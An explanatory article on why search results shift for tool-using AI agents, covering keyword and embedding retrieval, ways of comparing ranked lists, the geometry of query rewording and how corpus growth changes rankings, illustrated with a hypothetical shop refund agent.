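# Retrieval Instability in Tool-Using AI Agents

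## Retrieval, tool-using agents and what instability means

Retrieval instability is a change in the documents a search returns, or in their order, that the user's need does not justify. AI agents are programs in which a language model acts through software tools. Many agents look something up before they act, such as a refund rule, a customer record or the manual for an internal system. The model receives only the top few documents, so if those change, the agent's action can change too.

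In a hypothetical example, a homeware shop runs a support agent that can search the shop's policy pages and issue refunds. One customer writes, "My clearance lamp arrived damaged. Can I get a refund?" The agent's search returns five pages. The fourth contains the delivery damage policy, under which the shop refunds any damaged item within 30 days, including clearance stock. The agent approves the refund. Another customer, who ordered the same lamp on the same date and received it with the same damage, writes, "The lamp I got in your sale came broken and I want my money back." The search again returns five pages, but the first is the page with the rule against returning sale items, and the delivery damage page is missing. The agent denies the refund.

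The difference arose in the search, which returned different pages for the two messages. No policy changed between the messages, and the agent correctly applied the pages it had both times.

### From request to action

Before any customer writes, software splits the corpus (the collection of documents to search) into passages and builds an index, a data structure that makes the corpus quick to search. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field, that splitting text at a fixed length can cut it off mid-thought. A refund rule and its exception may then end up in separate passages, and a search may return one without the other.

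When a request arrives, the agent turns it into a query. The retriever, the component that takes a query and returns a ranked list, gives each passage a score. The older way to do this is by matching words. BM25, the standard keyword formula, gives document D the following score for query Q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl) ]

The sum runs over the words q in the query. f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |D| is the document's length, and avgdl is the average document length in the corpus. IDF(q), the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few documents contain. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, sets how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b, usually 0.75, sets how much the score is reduced for long documents. In the lamp case, "damaged" and "refund" both raise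 the score of the page on delivery damage. "Broken" and "money back" add nothing if the page lacks those words, while "sale" raises the score of the page on sale items. BM25 is known to handle paraphrase poorly, though Tang and colleagues consider it often the safer choice for rare strings such as product codes and names.

Embedding search narrows that gap. A neural network turns the query and each passage into embeddings, lists of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A passage's score is typically the inner product of its embedding and the query's. "Broken" and "damaged" have similar but not identical embeddings, so rewording a query still changes the scores a little. Many systems run both methods and merge the rankings.

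Comparing a query with every embedding in a large corpus is slow, so systems often use an approximate index that examines only a promising part of the collection. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Tallent and colleagues, 2025) describes three common designs. HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links embeddings into a graph and follows the links to search it. IVF (inverted file) divides embeddings into clusters, and LSH (locality-sensitive hashing) uses random projections to group similar items. Building any of the three can involve random choices, so two indexes of the same documents may return different neighbours.

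A reranker, a slower and more thorough model, may then reorder the candidates. In some systems the reranker is a language model instructed to rank a batch of passages.

In the last step, the system keeps the k highest-ranked documents, called the top-k, and puts them into the model's context, the text the model receives before it writes. This cut-off can turn a small change in score into a large change in what the model receives. Suppose the last document included scores 0.712 and the first one left out scores 0.709. The difference, 0.003, is the score margin. If a rewording lowers the higher score or raises the lower one by slightly more than this margin, the excluded document replaces the included one.

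Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model retrieved documents to use in its answer. An agent can also write a tool call, a structured instruction that the surrounding software carries out, such as an order to refund $40. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 test cases that called for a single action, leaving the task and tools unchanged. The three agents they tested became 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in roughly half of the cases, so a missing record did not reliably produce a refusal. The researchers removed the records on purpose, so the result shows only how a missing record affects the agent's action, not how often a ranking loses a record. In the lamp case, the agent could also have approved the second refund without seeing the rule that allows it, and anyone checking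 only outcomes would not have noticed that the search results had changed.

### The agent loop

In the simplest RAG systems, this path runs once, in an order the designer fixed in advance. In agentic search, the model decides whether to search, what to ask, how often, and when to stop. Tang and colleagues define agentic search by this control. They do not count a script that always searches five times as agentic, however elaborate, because the model does not control the next step.

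Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round of such an agent as

S → Y → A → O → S′

The state S consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model produces an output Y from S. The software parses Y into an action A, and the environment returns an observation O, which becomes part of the next state S′. When the action is a search, O is a list of documents, and the model writes its next query with those documents in its context. A page that drops out of the first search's results can therefore change what the agent searches for next. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of searches, tool calls and reasoning steps in one run.

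*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often agents repeat the loop in realistic work. Its benchmark simulates customer support at a financial company with 698 internal documents. In the standard search setups, the agent has one search tool, which returns ten documents at a time. The average task requires 18.6 documents, so a single search cannot return them all. With embedding search, agents made about ten searches per task. Using the same embedding model, Claude Opus 4.5 brought 57% of the necessary documents into its context, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off found 28%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the comparison still shows that measured retrieval quality depends partly on the agent writing the queries.

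*A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) finds that agents are more likely than people to repeat a query they have already sent, probably when they are stuck in a long loop. Repeating a query is wasted effort if the retriever is stable, but it lets anyone reading the logs test for instability. A different list of results for the same query is direct evidence that something in the search has changed.

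### Instability, inaccuracy and updating

A retriever can be stable and still be wrong. If the shop's search put an outdated refund page first for every wording of every request, all customers would get the same wrong answer, yet the search would score perfectly on any measure of stability. Instability can also be harmless, as when two wordings of a request bring up different pages that both contain the correct rule.

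A wrong action does not show that retrieval failed, either. Shi and colleagues also ran their agents with every necessary document already in the context, and the best model still completed only about 40% of the tasks. Those failures came from how the agents read and applied the documents, so steadier search would not have prevented them.

Search results should change when the relevant facts do. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and publishes a new page, the results should change, and so should some decisions. A retriever that kept returning the old page would be stable but wrong. Whether a change counts as instability therefore depends on the user's need. It counts if nothing about the question, or the facts that bear on it, calls for different documents. For example, if two hundred new pages about garden furniture push the page on delivery damage out of the top five,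 that is instability, even though the corpus has changed.

Some cases in between are harder. A new page might restate the old rule more clearly and replace the old page in the list, which changes the ranking but arguably improves it. Comparing lists cannot settle this, so someone has to judge whether the new document serves the need as well as the old one did.

### Where the change comes from

The outcome in the lamp case depends on how the query is worded. Query reformulation means expressing the same need in different words, and both people and agents do it all the time. The two customers worded the same need differently, and an agent that rewrites a customer's message before searching rewords it again.

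The corpus and its index can also change while the query stays the same. Staff add and delete pages, and engineers rebuild the index or switch to another embedding model, so the scores shift. BM25 scores depend on the average document length in the collection and the number of documents that contain each word, so adding a document can change the scores of old ones. A snapshot is one fixed state of the corpus and its index. Comparing two searches is of little use without knowing whether both ran on the same snapshot.

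An agent that searches the web usually depends on somebody else's search service. The operator can change the ranking or the collection without notice, and the agent's developer has no snapshot to go back to.

The remaining source of instability is the agent itself. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a refund dispute, in which a few different tokens turn a call that looks up the order into one that passes the case to a human. Random draws can also change the words of a query. Developers often set the temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Some variation remains because providers process many users' requests together in batches,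 and the composition of a batch can change the probabilities very slightly, enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. A database, web page or search index can also change regardless of the temperature setting.

An agent's choices can vary between runs without any ranking instability. If one run searches for the refund rule and another searches for the customer's order history, the lists should differ because the agent asked for different things. But variation in the agent's choices can also expose ranking instability. Suppose a random draw makes the agent write "broken lamp" in one run and "damaged lamp" in the next. The need is the same, so if the policy page appears in only one of the lists, the ranking is unstable. To help tell these cases apart, an engineer can take the queries from both runs' logs and send each one several times to the same snapshot. If each query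 returns the same list every time, the search is repeatable and the difference between the runs began with the queries. The engineer still has to judge whether those queries expressed the same need.

A model may also phrase its answer differently after reading identical documents. That is variation in the writing and says nothing about the search.

### Comparing two ranked lists

Researchers use a few similarity measures to describe how much a list has changed. The two searches from the lamp case serve as an example, with a letter standing for each page.

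| Rank | "arrived damaged … refund" | "came broken … money back" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: How refunds work | B: Returning sale items |
| 2 | B: Returning sale items | A: How refunds work |
| 3 | C: Return shipping | F: Sale dates |
| 4 | D: Delivery damage | C: Return shipping |
| 5 | E: Processing times | G: Price adjustments |

Set overlap is the share of top-k results that appear in both lists. Here A, B and C appear in both, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

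Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared documents by the number of distinct documents across both lists. Here the lists share three of seven distinct documents, A to G, so the result is 3/7, or about 0.43. For lists of equal length, Jaccard similarity carries the same information as set overlap on a different scale, so a Jaccard value of 0.43 indicates the same level of agreement as an overlap of 0.6.

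Unlike either of these measures, Kendall's tau takes account of order. It is the number of document pairs that stand in the same order in both lists, minus the number that stand in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical order. Corsi and Urbano (2024) point out in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that tau cannot compare lists that have only some items in common. The usual workaround, which Wang and colleagues also use, is to compute it on the shared documents alone. In the example, those are A, B and C. The lists disagree on the order of A and B but agree on the other two pairs, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. This workaround ignores documents that appear in only one list. If the second list had been A, B, C, F, G, tau would have been 1, even though the page on delivery damage would still be missing.

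Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists like these. It computes the set overlap at every depth, starting with the first document only, then the first two, and so on, and takes a weighted average in which the top ranks count most:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · A(d), for d = 1, 2, 3, …

A(d) is the share of the top d documents that the two lists have in common. In the example, it is 0, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5 at depths 1 to 5. The persistence p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights fall with depth. RBO is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists.

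The formula for rank-biased overlap (RBO) continues to infinite depth, but agents work with short lists. With p at 0.9, the first five depths carry only 41% of the total weight, and the rest depends on an assumption about ranks that never reach the model. With p at 0.5, they carry 97%. Webber and colleagues provide lower and upper bounds and an extrapolated value for such cases, but an RBO figure is still hard to interpret without its p and depth. Tied scores can also distort RBO. Corsi and Urbano found that 26% of the documents shared a score with others in the runs that research groups submitted to a long-standing web search evaluation between 2009 and 2014. Breaking such ties by document number puts the tied documents in the same order in both lists, which makes the lists look more alike than they are.

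None of these numbers reflects which document went missing. Losing only page D would leave an overlap of 0.8, but the customer would still not get a refund. Losing E, F and G would not affect anyone.

### What average accuracy hides

Most evaluations of agents report accuracy, the share of tasks solved. Suppose an agent handles four refund requests, each worded in two ways. With the first wording, it gets requests one and two right and three and four wrong. With the second, it gets one and three right and two and four wrong. Accuracy is 50% both times, but half of the customers got a different result because of how they or the agent phrased things. The fourth request may also have gone from one wrong decision to another, such as from a refund of the wrong amount to a refusal, and accuracy would not reflect that either.

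The same cancelling happens in real systems when documents change, which Ning and Li (2026) call accuracy-blind answer churn in *Same Agent, Different Answers*. It also happens when the software around the model changes. Lin and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.8-Flash in two harnesses, the programs that pass the model its instructions and execute its tool calls. Average success over 570 cases differed by 2.8 percentage points, which most teams would regard as a tie. But when the researchers counted a case as solved if at least two of three runs succeeded, the harnesses disagreed on 134 cases, almost a quarter of the total. One harness alone solved 75 of these, and the other alone solved 59. Some of those disagreements must be ordinary variation between runs, since three runs are few, but we can't tell how many without a baseline that compares a harness with itself. Benchmarks such as τ-Knowledge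 capture that kind of variation with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task.

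## Why rewording a query changes the results

A retriever scores documents using only the query's wording, so rewording the query changes the scores even when the user's need stays the same. For embedding search, a short calculation shows how much rewording is guaranteed to leave the ranking unchanged.

### How far a query can safely move

Let q be the embedding of the original query, and let a and b be the embeddings of two documents, with a ranked above b. A document's score is the inner product of its embedding with the query's, so the score margin m is

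m = q · a − q · b = q · (a − b)

The reworded query has a slightly different embedding, q + δ, where δ is the movement. The new margin is

m′ = (q + δ) · (a − b) = m + δ · (a − b)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The movement can therefore take at most ‖δ‖ · ‖a − b‖ off the margin, where the double bars stand for length. So a is certain to stay above b as long as

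‖δ‖ · ‖a − b‖ < m

In many systems, every embedding has length 1, so the inner product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and two embeddings with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. If two documents score 0.712 and 0.709 and have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the margin between their scores is 0.003 and they are √0.4, or about 0.63, apart. The query can then move 0.003 / 0.63, or about 0.005, without any risk of changing their order. Even a paraphrase with a cosine of 0.95 to the original query moves it by √0.1, or about 0.32, which is more than sixty times as far.

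The two documents may not swap, because the condition describes the worst case, in which the query moves exactly in the direction from a to b. Moving in the opposite direction widens the margin, and moving at right angles doesn't change it. If the paraphrase moved the query in a random direction in 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, the margin would typically change by about 0.007, and b would overtake a in roughly a third of cases. Real paraphrases don't move the query in random directions. A well-trained embedding model should make most of the movement irrelevant to the ranking, but a word such as "sale" may move the query directly towards the wrong page.

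To guarantee that no paraphrase at that distance changes the results, the margin would have to be about 0.2 (0.32 × 0.63). The fifth and sixth pages score 0.712 and 0.709, and in a list like that, a gap of 0.2 between neighbouring results would be very unusual. In practice, the condition is more useful for finding fragile rankings than for certifying stable ones.

For an agent, the pairs that matter most have one document on each side of the top-k cut-off, because the retrieved set stays the same as long as every included document ranks above every excluded one. How easily a pair swaps depends on the distance between the documents as well as the margin between their scores, so the pair with the smallest margin is not always the most fragile. Two near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.98 are only 0.2 apart, so with a margin of 0.003 they keep their order if the query embedding moves by less than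 0.015. Two very different pages with a cosine of 0.2 and a margin of 0.006 can swap after a movement of only 0.005. Swapping near-duplicates is often harmless, but not if they are the old and new versions of a refund page and differ in a single number.

### Missing words in keyword search

Because BM25 adds up a separate score for each query word, a single synonym can cost a page most of its total.

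Suppose the query is "damaged lamp refund", all pages have average length, and k₁ is 1.2. A word that occurs f times in a page then adds IDF · 2.2f / (f + 1.2) to its score. The page on delivery damage contains "damaged" four times and "refund" twice. The page on returning sale items contains "refund" three times but not "damaged", and neither page contains "lamp". If "damaged" has an IDF of 3 and the more common "refund" has an IDF of 1, the delivery damage page scores 3 × 1.69 + 1 × 1.38, or 6.45, and the sale page scores 1.57.

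If the customer writes "broken" instead of "damaged", and the delivery damage page never uses "broken", that page's score falls to 1.38 and the sale page overtakes it. One synonym removes a lead of almost five points, so a wide margin protects the ranking less than it seems to. Distinctive words have the highest IDF, so losing a match on one lowers the score most.

Saha, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explaining Query Expansion Performance in Information Retrieval*, call this the vocabulary mismatch problem, in which searchers and authors use different terms for the same concept. They also write BM25 as an inner product of vectors with one number for every word in the vocabulary, so the margin condition applies to keyword search as well. Replacing a word moves the query vector a long way along two of those dimensions, while reordering the words doesn't move it.

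A common remedy is query expansion, in which software adds related terms to the query before searching. Adding "damaged" to a query about a broken lamp would restore the lost match. Expansion improves results on average, but Saha and colleagues note that automatic methods worsen the results for a non-trivial number of queries.

### The theory of unstable neighbours

Embedding search can match "broken" with "damaged", but it relies on distances in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers have long asked whether distances in such spaces still distinguish near documents from far ones.

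In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) call a query unstable for a given small number ε if most points in the data are less than (1 + ε) times as far from the query as its nearest neighbour is. With ε at 0.01, most documents would be less than 1% farther from the query than the nearest one. Moving the query towards almost any of them, by a few per cent of the distance to the nearest document, could then rank the chosen document first.

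Their main theorem gives a condition under which this happens. Relative variance measures how much distances vary compared with their average size:

relative variance = Var(distance) / (mean distance)²

If this quantity approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, then for any fixed ε the probability approaches 1 that

farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) · nearest distance

The proof divides every distance by the mean distance. If the relative variance goes to zero, each rescaled distance approaches 1. With a fixed number of points, the largest and smallest rescaled distances also approach 1, and so does their ratio.

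The simplest case in which the condition holds is when the coordinates are independent. The squared distance between two points is then a sum of independent contributions, one per dimension. Its average grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, but its typical variation grows only with √d, so the relative variation shrinks as 1/√d. It is 16 times smaller in 768 dimensions than in 3. In simulations with a million points, Beyer and colleagues found that in one dimension the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest, but in twenty dimensions it was only about four times as far.

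The theorem concerns relative distances and shows only that the gap between the nearest and farthest points does not grow as fast as the distance to the nearest point. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that the gap itself need not shrink to zero.

Beyer and colleagues also identified exceptions. If points that seem to occupy many dimensions really vary along only a few, distances behave as they would in a space with only those few. Distances also remain informative if the data forms tight clusters and the query falls inside one, because that cluster is clearly closer than the rest. But the order of the points within the cluster soon becomes meaningless, and they considered it proper to retrieve the whole cluster, which an agent cannot do if it reads only five of a shop's thirty pages on returns.

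### Do trained embeddings fit the theory?

Two papers from 2026 draw nearly opposite lessons from this theory. Lopez Fune (2026) argues in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* that high dimension itself makes retrieval fragile. The experiments used sets of 500 artificial points with independent coordinates, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the gap between the best and second-best cosine scores narrowed, small disturbances changed the top result more often, and the overlap between the original and disturbed result lists fell sharply. Beyond about 100 dimensions, the cosine similarities between points lay in a very narrow band, and most text embeddings have far more dimensions than that.

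In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that vector search works in practice. They rely on Durrant and Kabán's 2009 converse to the theorem, which states that the search problem is stable if the relative variance does not approach zero and the database is large enough. They then took real embeddings from ColBERT, a retrieval model that stores a separate embedding for each token, and divided the farthest distance by the nearest for every query in five standard test collections. The lowest ratio in each collection was between 1.91 and 2.59, whereas full concentration would give a ratio close to 1.

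The assumption of independent coordinates is the weakest part of Lopez Fune's case. An embedding model learns to place related texts together, which makes its coordinates depend on one another. The textbook *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) explains that data that appears high-dimensional lies on or near a surface of much lower dimension. Lakshman and colleagues cite measurements of this intrinsic dimension between 20 and 60 for embeddings from transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Lopez Fune acknowledges that the structure of real embeddings could weaken or strengthen the effect.

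Using only 500 points also makes the problem look worse than it would in a large corpus with the same distribution. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that the contrast between near and far points increases with the size of the database.

In the simulations, scores and the gaps between them shrink roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If a rewording moves the query a fixed distance in a random direction, its effect on those gaps also shrinks as 1/√d, so smaller gaps alone don't prove that results become less stable. Whether high dimension causes more results to swap places depends on how paraphrases move queries, which the simulations can't show because they use artificial points and include no paraphrases.

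The optimistic case also has weaknesses. An intrinsic dimension of 20 to 60 is not low, since Beyer and colleagues saw problems between 10 and 20. Lakshman and colleagues found that approximate search got worse on unstructured random data with only 32 dimensions, although the same indexes kept their quality on clustered data. A ratio of about 2 is also below the factor of four that Beyer and colleagues treated as a warning sign, though theirs was an average over queries, not the worst case. Lakshman and colleagues also point out that measurements on ColBERT's embeddings cannot confirm a theorem about ever-growing dimension, because those embeddings have a fixed size.

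More importantly for agents, stability in this formal sense compares the nearest document with the farthest, but an agent's results depend on the gap between the last document included and the first one left out. A search can become stable without any change in that gap. Lakshman and colleagues prove that an unstable search becomes stable if it adds a large enough penalty to the distance of any document with the wrong tag. Suppose the shop tags its pages and applies such a penalty to every page outside the returns category. The search now counts as stable, but the returns pages are as far from the query as before, so a margin of 0.003 between the fifth and sixth nearest pages stays the same.

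Trained embeddings can therefore reliably separate returns pages from garden furniture pages and still rank the returns pages in an order that changes easily. Before agents existed, researchers had already begun to study how often rewording changes that order.

### How much people's wordings vary

For *UQV100*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues wrote a short backstory for each of 100 search topics and asked 263 crowd workers what they would type. In one backstory, the reader is thinking of buying a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and wonders what it costs. The workers supplied 10,835 queries. After spelling correction, each topic had about 58 different wordings on average, ranging from 19 to 101.

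The same team then measured how this variety affects rankings. In *Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2017) ran the wordings through five search systems. For each system and topic, they merged all the rankings into one consensus ranking, then compared each wording's ranking with it using RBO with p set to 0.9, which gives most of the weight to roughly the first ten results. The average RBO was below 0.25 for about a quarter of the topics and above 0.5 for only about 12%. Two individual wordings probably agree even less with each other than with the consensus, since the consensus draws on both.

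Results tended to be less consistent for topics with more wordings and for topics that people expected to need more searches, but both relationships were weak. Consistency was also only weakly related to the quality of the top results. The researchers give the example of two lists of respected newspapers that share no titles. Both lists might be equally useful, but someone who reworded the search would not find the same newspapers.

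Wording also affected the quality of the results. For one of the five systems, Bailey and colleagues compared NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the most credit for relevant documents near the top. The average wording scored 0.34, the most popular wording 0.41, and the best wording for each topic 0.50. Identifying the best wordings required the relevance judgments, so nobody could have picked them in advance. The best wording often depended on the quality measure.

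These figures overstate the effect of rewording alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (Penha, Câmara and Hauff, 2021) sorted the differences between several hundred pairs of UQV100 queries into types. About 43% of the differences changed what the query asked for. For example, one worker asked which spiders can bite a gardener, and another, given the same backstory, asked about the signs of a spider bite. A good retriever should return different pages for those two queries. The other 57% of the differences changed only the form of the query.

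### Which rewordings do the most damage

Penha and colleagues next tested the changes that preserve meaning. They wrote software to reword 243 queries from two test collections, TREC-DL-2019 and ANTIQUE, and discarded rewordings they judged to have changed the meaning. They ran the rest through seven ranking systems. Two used only keyword matching, and the other five used a neural reranker to reorder BM25's top 100 results. They scored the results by nDCG@10, the NDCG of the first ten results.

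| Change | Example | Average loss, TREC-DL-2019 | Average loss, ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | raspberry pi → raspeberry pi | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Paraphrase | cures for a bald spot → cures for baldness | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Question to keywords | how does zinc relate to wilson's disease → zinc wilson's disease | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Word order | right pelvic pain causes → causes pelvic pain right | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

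Overall, rewording the queries reduced retrieval quality by about 20%. The models in this study are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of which rewordings lost the most fits the mechanism. A misspelling can make a query's most distinctive word match nothing. Changing the word order left BM25's score on TREC-DL-2019 unchanged at 0.4795, because BM25 ignores word order.

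The effect of paraphrasing varies widely around its average, depending on the method. Paraphrases from a model trained to reword questions barely affected BM25, whose score fell from 0.480 to 0.472. Replacing one word with a dictionary synonym lowered the score to 0.349, even though only 16 of the 43 queries had an acceptable synonym and the rest were unchanged. The loss on those 16 queries therefore averaged about 0.35.

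Some of that loss may have come from rewordings that changed the query's meaning. One rewording the researchers accepted turned "durable medical equipment" into "long lasting medical equipment". In American health insurance, the original phrase is a fixed term for items such as wheelchairs, so the new query arguably has a different meaning. The same thing can happen with a company's internal documents, where ordinary words often have technical meanings.

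To find out which part of the system was failing, Penha and colleagues ran the BM25 keyword search with the original query and gave the reworded query only to the reranker. The average loss fell from 20% to 9%, so keyword search accounted for more than half of the original loss. The neural rerankers also reacted to wording even when the candidates stayed the same.

Misspellings probably matter less when an agent writes its own queries, since language models rarely misspell words. They still matter if the agent passes a customer's message directly to the search tool. Paraphrasing is harder to avoid, because an agent paraphrases whenever it turns a conversation into a query.

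### Different users, different wordings

In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) studied how search results differ between users. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 129 queries, drawn from two later years of the evaluation behind TREC-DL-2019, as different kinds of users might phrase it, including a child, a domain expert, a non-native speaker of English, and someone searching by voice. They then ran about 7,000 rewordings through 15 retrieval systems.

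Child-profile queries and deliberately misspelled queries scored lowest on every system. On the 2022 queries, the novice and non-native profiles scored significantly lower than the original wordings, while the expert and native profiles scored significantly higher. Among changes to form alone, misspelling lowered scores the most, followed by paraphrasing, switching between questions and keywords, and changing word order.

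The child result calls for caution because GPT-4 had instructions to misspell words in that profile, and human judges agreed that only 67% of a sample of its queries kept the original meaning. A separate persona, a curious boy called Noah, is a fairer test of vocabulary. The judges agreed that 92% of his sampled queries kept the meaning, yet his versions of the 2022 queries still did significantly worse than the originals. Everyday words seem to be a disadvantage when the documents use more formal ones.

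The original wordings may also have had an unfair advantage. In the 2021 test, most systems did best with the original queries, and Alaofi and colleagues suspect this is because the corpus included passages that Bing had found for those queries. The 2022 test used queries that had not contributed to the corpus, and several profiles beat the originals. If the earlier TREC-DL-2019 collection had the same bias, Penha and colleagues' figures overstate how much rewording lowers scores in a corpus that wasn't built around particular queries. The bias may also explain why shortening questions to keywords lowered scores in the older study but raised them in the 2022 test.

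Software-written queries are an imperfect substitute for human ones. *Validating Simulations of User Query Variants* (Breuer, Fuhr and Schaer, 2022) compared simulated queries with those of eight people. The best simulations came close to the real queries in retrieval quality but were poor at reproducing people's exact words, which BM25 depends on. The simulators were much simpler than GPT-4, so the findings may not apply to it. The problem is also smaller for agents, because a language model writes their queries too.

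### Does embedding search escape the problem?

Penha and colleagues tested only systems that begin with a keyword search, so their results don't show how rewording affects systems that search by embeddings alone. Alaofi and colleagues included one such system, ANCE, among the 15 they tested. The user profile had a large effect on quality, but the systems differed little in how they responded to the profiles. Wordings that lowered quality in one system generally lowered it in the others.

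Their example of a question about antibiotics shows how this average can conceal large differences on a single query. The scores are nDCG@10.

| Wording | BM25 | ANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Scientist: "Coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use" | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrase: "What to do when antibiotics make you queasy" | 0.35 | 0.50 |
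| Non-native speaker: "What should one do when antibiotics make feel sick" | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Child: "How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up?" | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The scientist's formal wording reduced BM25's score to zero but improved ANCE's. Embeddings are meant to bridge this kind of gap between a query's vocabulary and a document's. ANCE did less well with the child's wording, which mentions neither antibiotics nor nausea, and scored below BM25.

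Stronger embedding models have since replaced ANCE and may well place paraphrases closer together, which would move the query less and make swaps less likely. But the margin condition applies to any system that ranks by inner product. A paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original still moves the query by 0.14, almost thirty times the safe movement for a margin of 0.003.

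## What happens when documents, indexes or embedding models change

An identical query can return different documents because the collection has changed. The most common change is growth, and a short calculation predicts its effect on embedding search.

### How many old results survive

Suppose a corpus of n documents gains m new ones. Suppose also that the new documents resemble the old, so that any document, old or new, is equally likely to take any given place in a query's ranking. Each place in the new top-k then goes to an old document with probability n / (n + m). An old document that takes one of these places must have been in the top-k before, because new arrivals can push it down but never up. The expected share of old results that stay is therefore

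share kept = n / (n + m)

which is the old corpus size divided by the new one. The formula does not contain k, so the expected share is the same for the top five as for the top fifty.

Wang and Tallent's test results fit this formula closely. They used ReproRAG, their software for checking whether embedding search gives repeatable results. They indexed about 7,920 passages from MS MARCO, a large collection of web text, and recorded the top 50 results for each of 100 queries. Then they added about 1,980 passages to the same index and repeated the queries. The formula predicts that 7,920 / 9,900, or 80%, of the old results will stay in the top 50. The measured averages were 79.3% for HNSW, 80.6% for IVF and 80.4% for LSH.

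The surviving documents also kept their order exactly, with a Kendall's tau of 1.000 for all three index types. This follows from how embedding search scores documents, although Wang and Tallent call it their most striking result. A document's score depends only on its own embedding and the query's, so new documents can push old ones out of the results but cannot reorder those that remain.

For individual HNSW queries, the share kept ranged from 64% to 92%, which Wang and Tallent take as a sign that some queries are much more sensitive to new documents than others. Chance alone would produce a spread almost as wide. If each of the 50 places had an 80% chance of holding an old document, the standard deviation would be 5.6 percentage points, and the lowest and highest of 100 queries would typically fall near 66% and 94%.

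A result's chance of staying in the list can differ greatly from the average, depending on its rank. If a corpus grows by a quarter, the first of five results almost always stays in the top five, because five new documents would have to rank above it to push it out. The fifth stays only if no new document ranks above it, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. In the lamp example, the page on delivery damage was fourth, so it would stay in the list about 74% of the time.

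The assumption behind the formula held in this test because both batches came from the same collection. A real corpus tends to grow one topic at a time. Two hundred new pages about garden furniture would rarely displace a page on returns in embedding search, because they would score low for a question about refunds. Twenty new pages on returns would compete directly with the shop's existing thirty. Counting only those competitors, the formula predicts that 30/50, or 60%, of the old results will stay. The formula does not apply if someone writes documents to outrank the existing ones.

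Deletion has the opposite effect. If the shop removes a random tenth of its pages, the average result list loses a tenth of its entries, and lower-ranked pages move up to fill the gaps. Editing a page changes its embedding, so its score can rise or fall.

### Keyword search can also reorder old documents

BM25 scores, by contrast, also depend on the rest of the corpus, partly through the inverse document frequency (IDF). A common version of its formula is

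IDF(q) = ln[ 1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5) ]

where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n(q) is the number that contain the word q.

Suppose the homeware shop has 1,000 pages and a customer's query is "damaged lamp". The page on delivery damage contains "damaged" four times but never "lamp", and a page on lamp care contains "lamp" four times but never "damaged". The shop then adds 200 garden furniture pages, each with one sentence on reporting damaged items. All pages have the same length, and k₁ is 1.2.

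| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the corpus | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Pages containing "damaged" | 20 | 220 |
| Pages containing "lamp" | 40 | 40 |
| IDF of "damaged" | 3.89 | 1.70 |
| IDF of "lamp" | 3.21 | 3.39 |
| Score of the delivery damage page | 6.58 | 2.87 |
| Score of the lamp care page | 5.43 | 5.74 |

The two old pages swap places, although nobody has edited either. The new pages score 1.70 each and rank below both, so looking through the results would not reveal the cause.

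Such a swap requires a query with at least two words, since a change in one word's IDF scales every score for a one-word query by the same factor. It also requires the number of pages containing a query word to grow at a different rate from the corpus. If the shop doubled its corpus and the number of pages containing "damaged" doubled too, the word's IDF would barely change, from 3.89 to 3.90. Adding many long pages can also reorder results, because it raises the average document length, which reduces the penalty on long documents more than on short ones.

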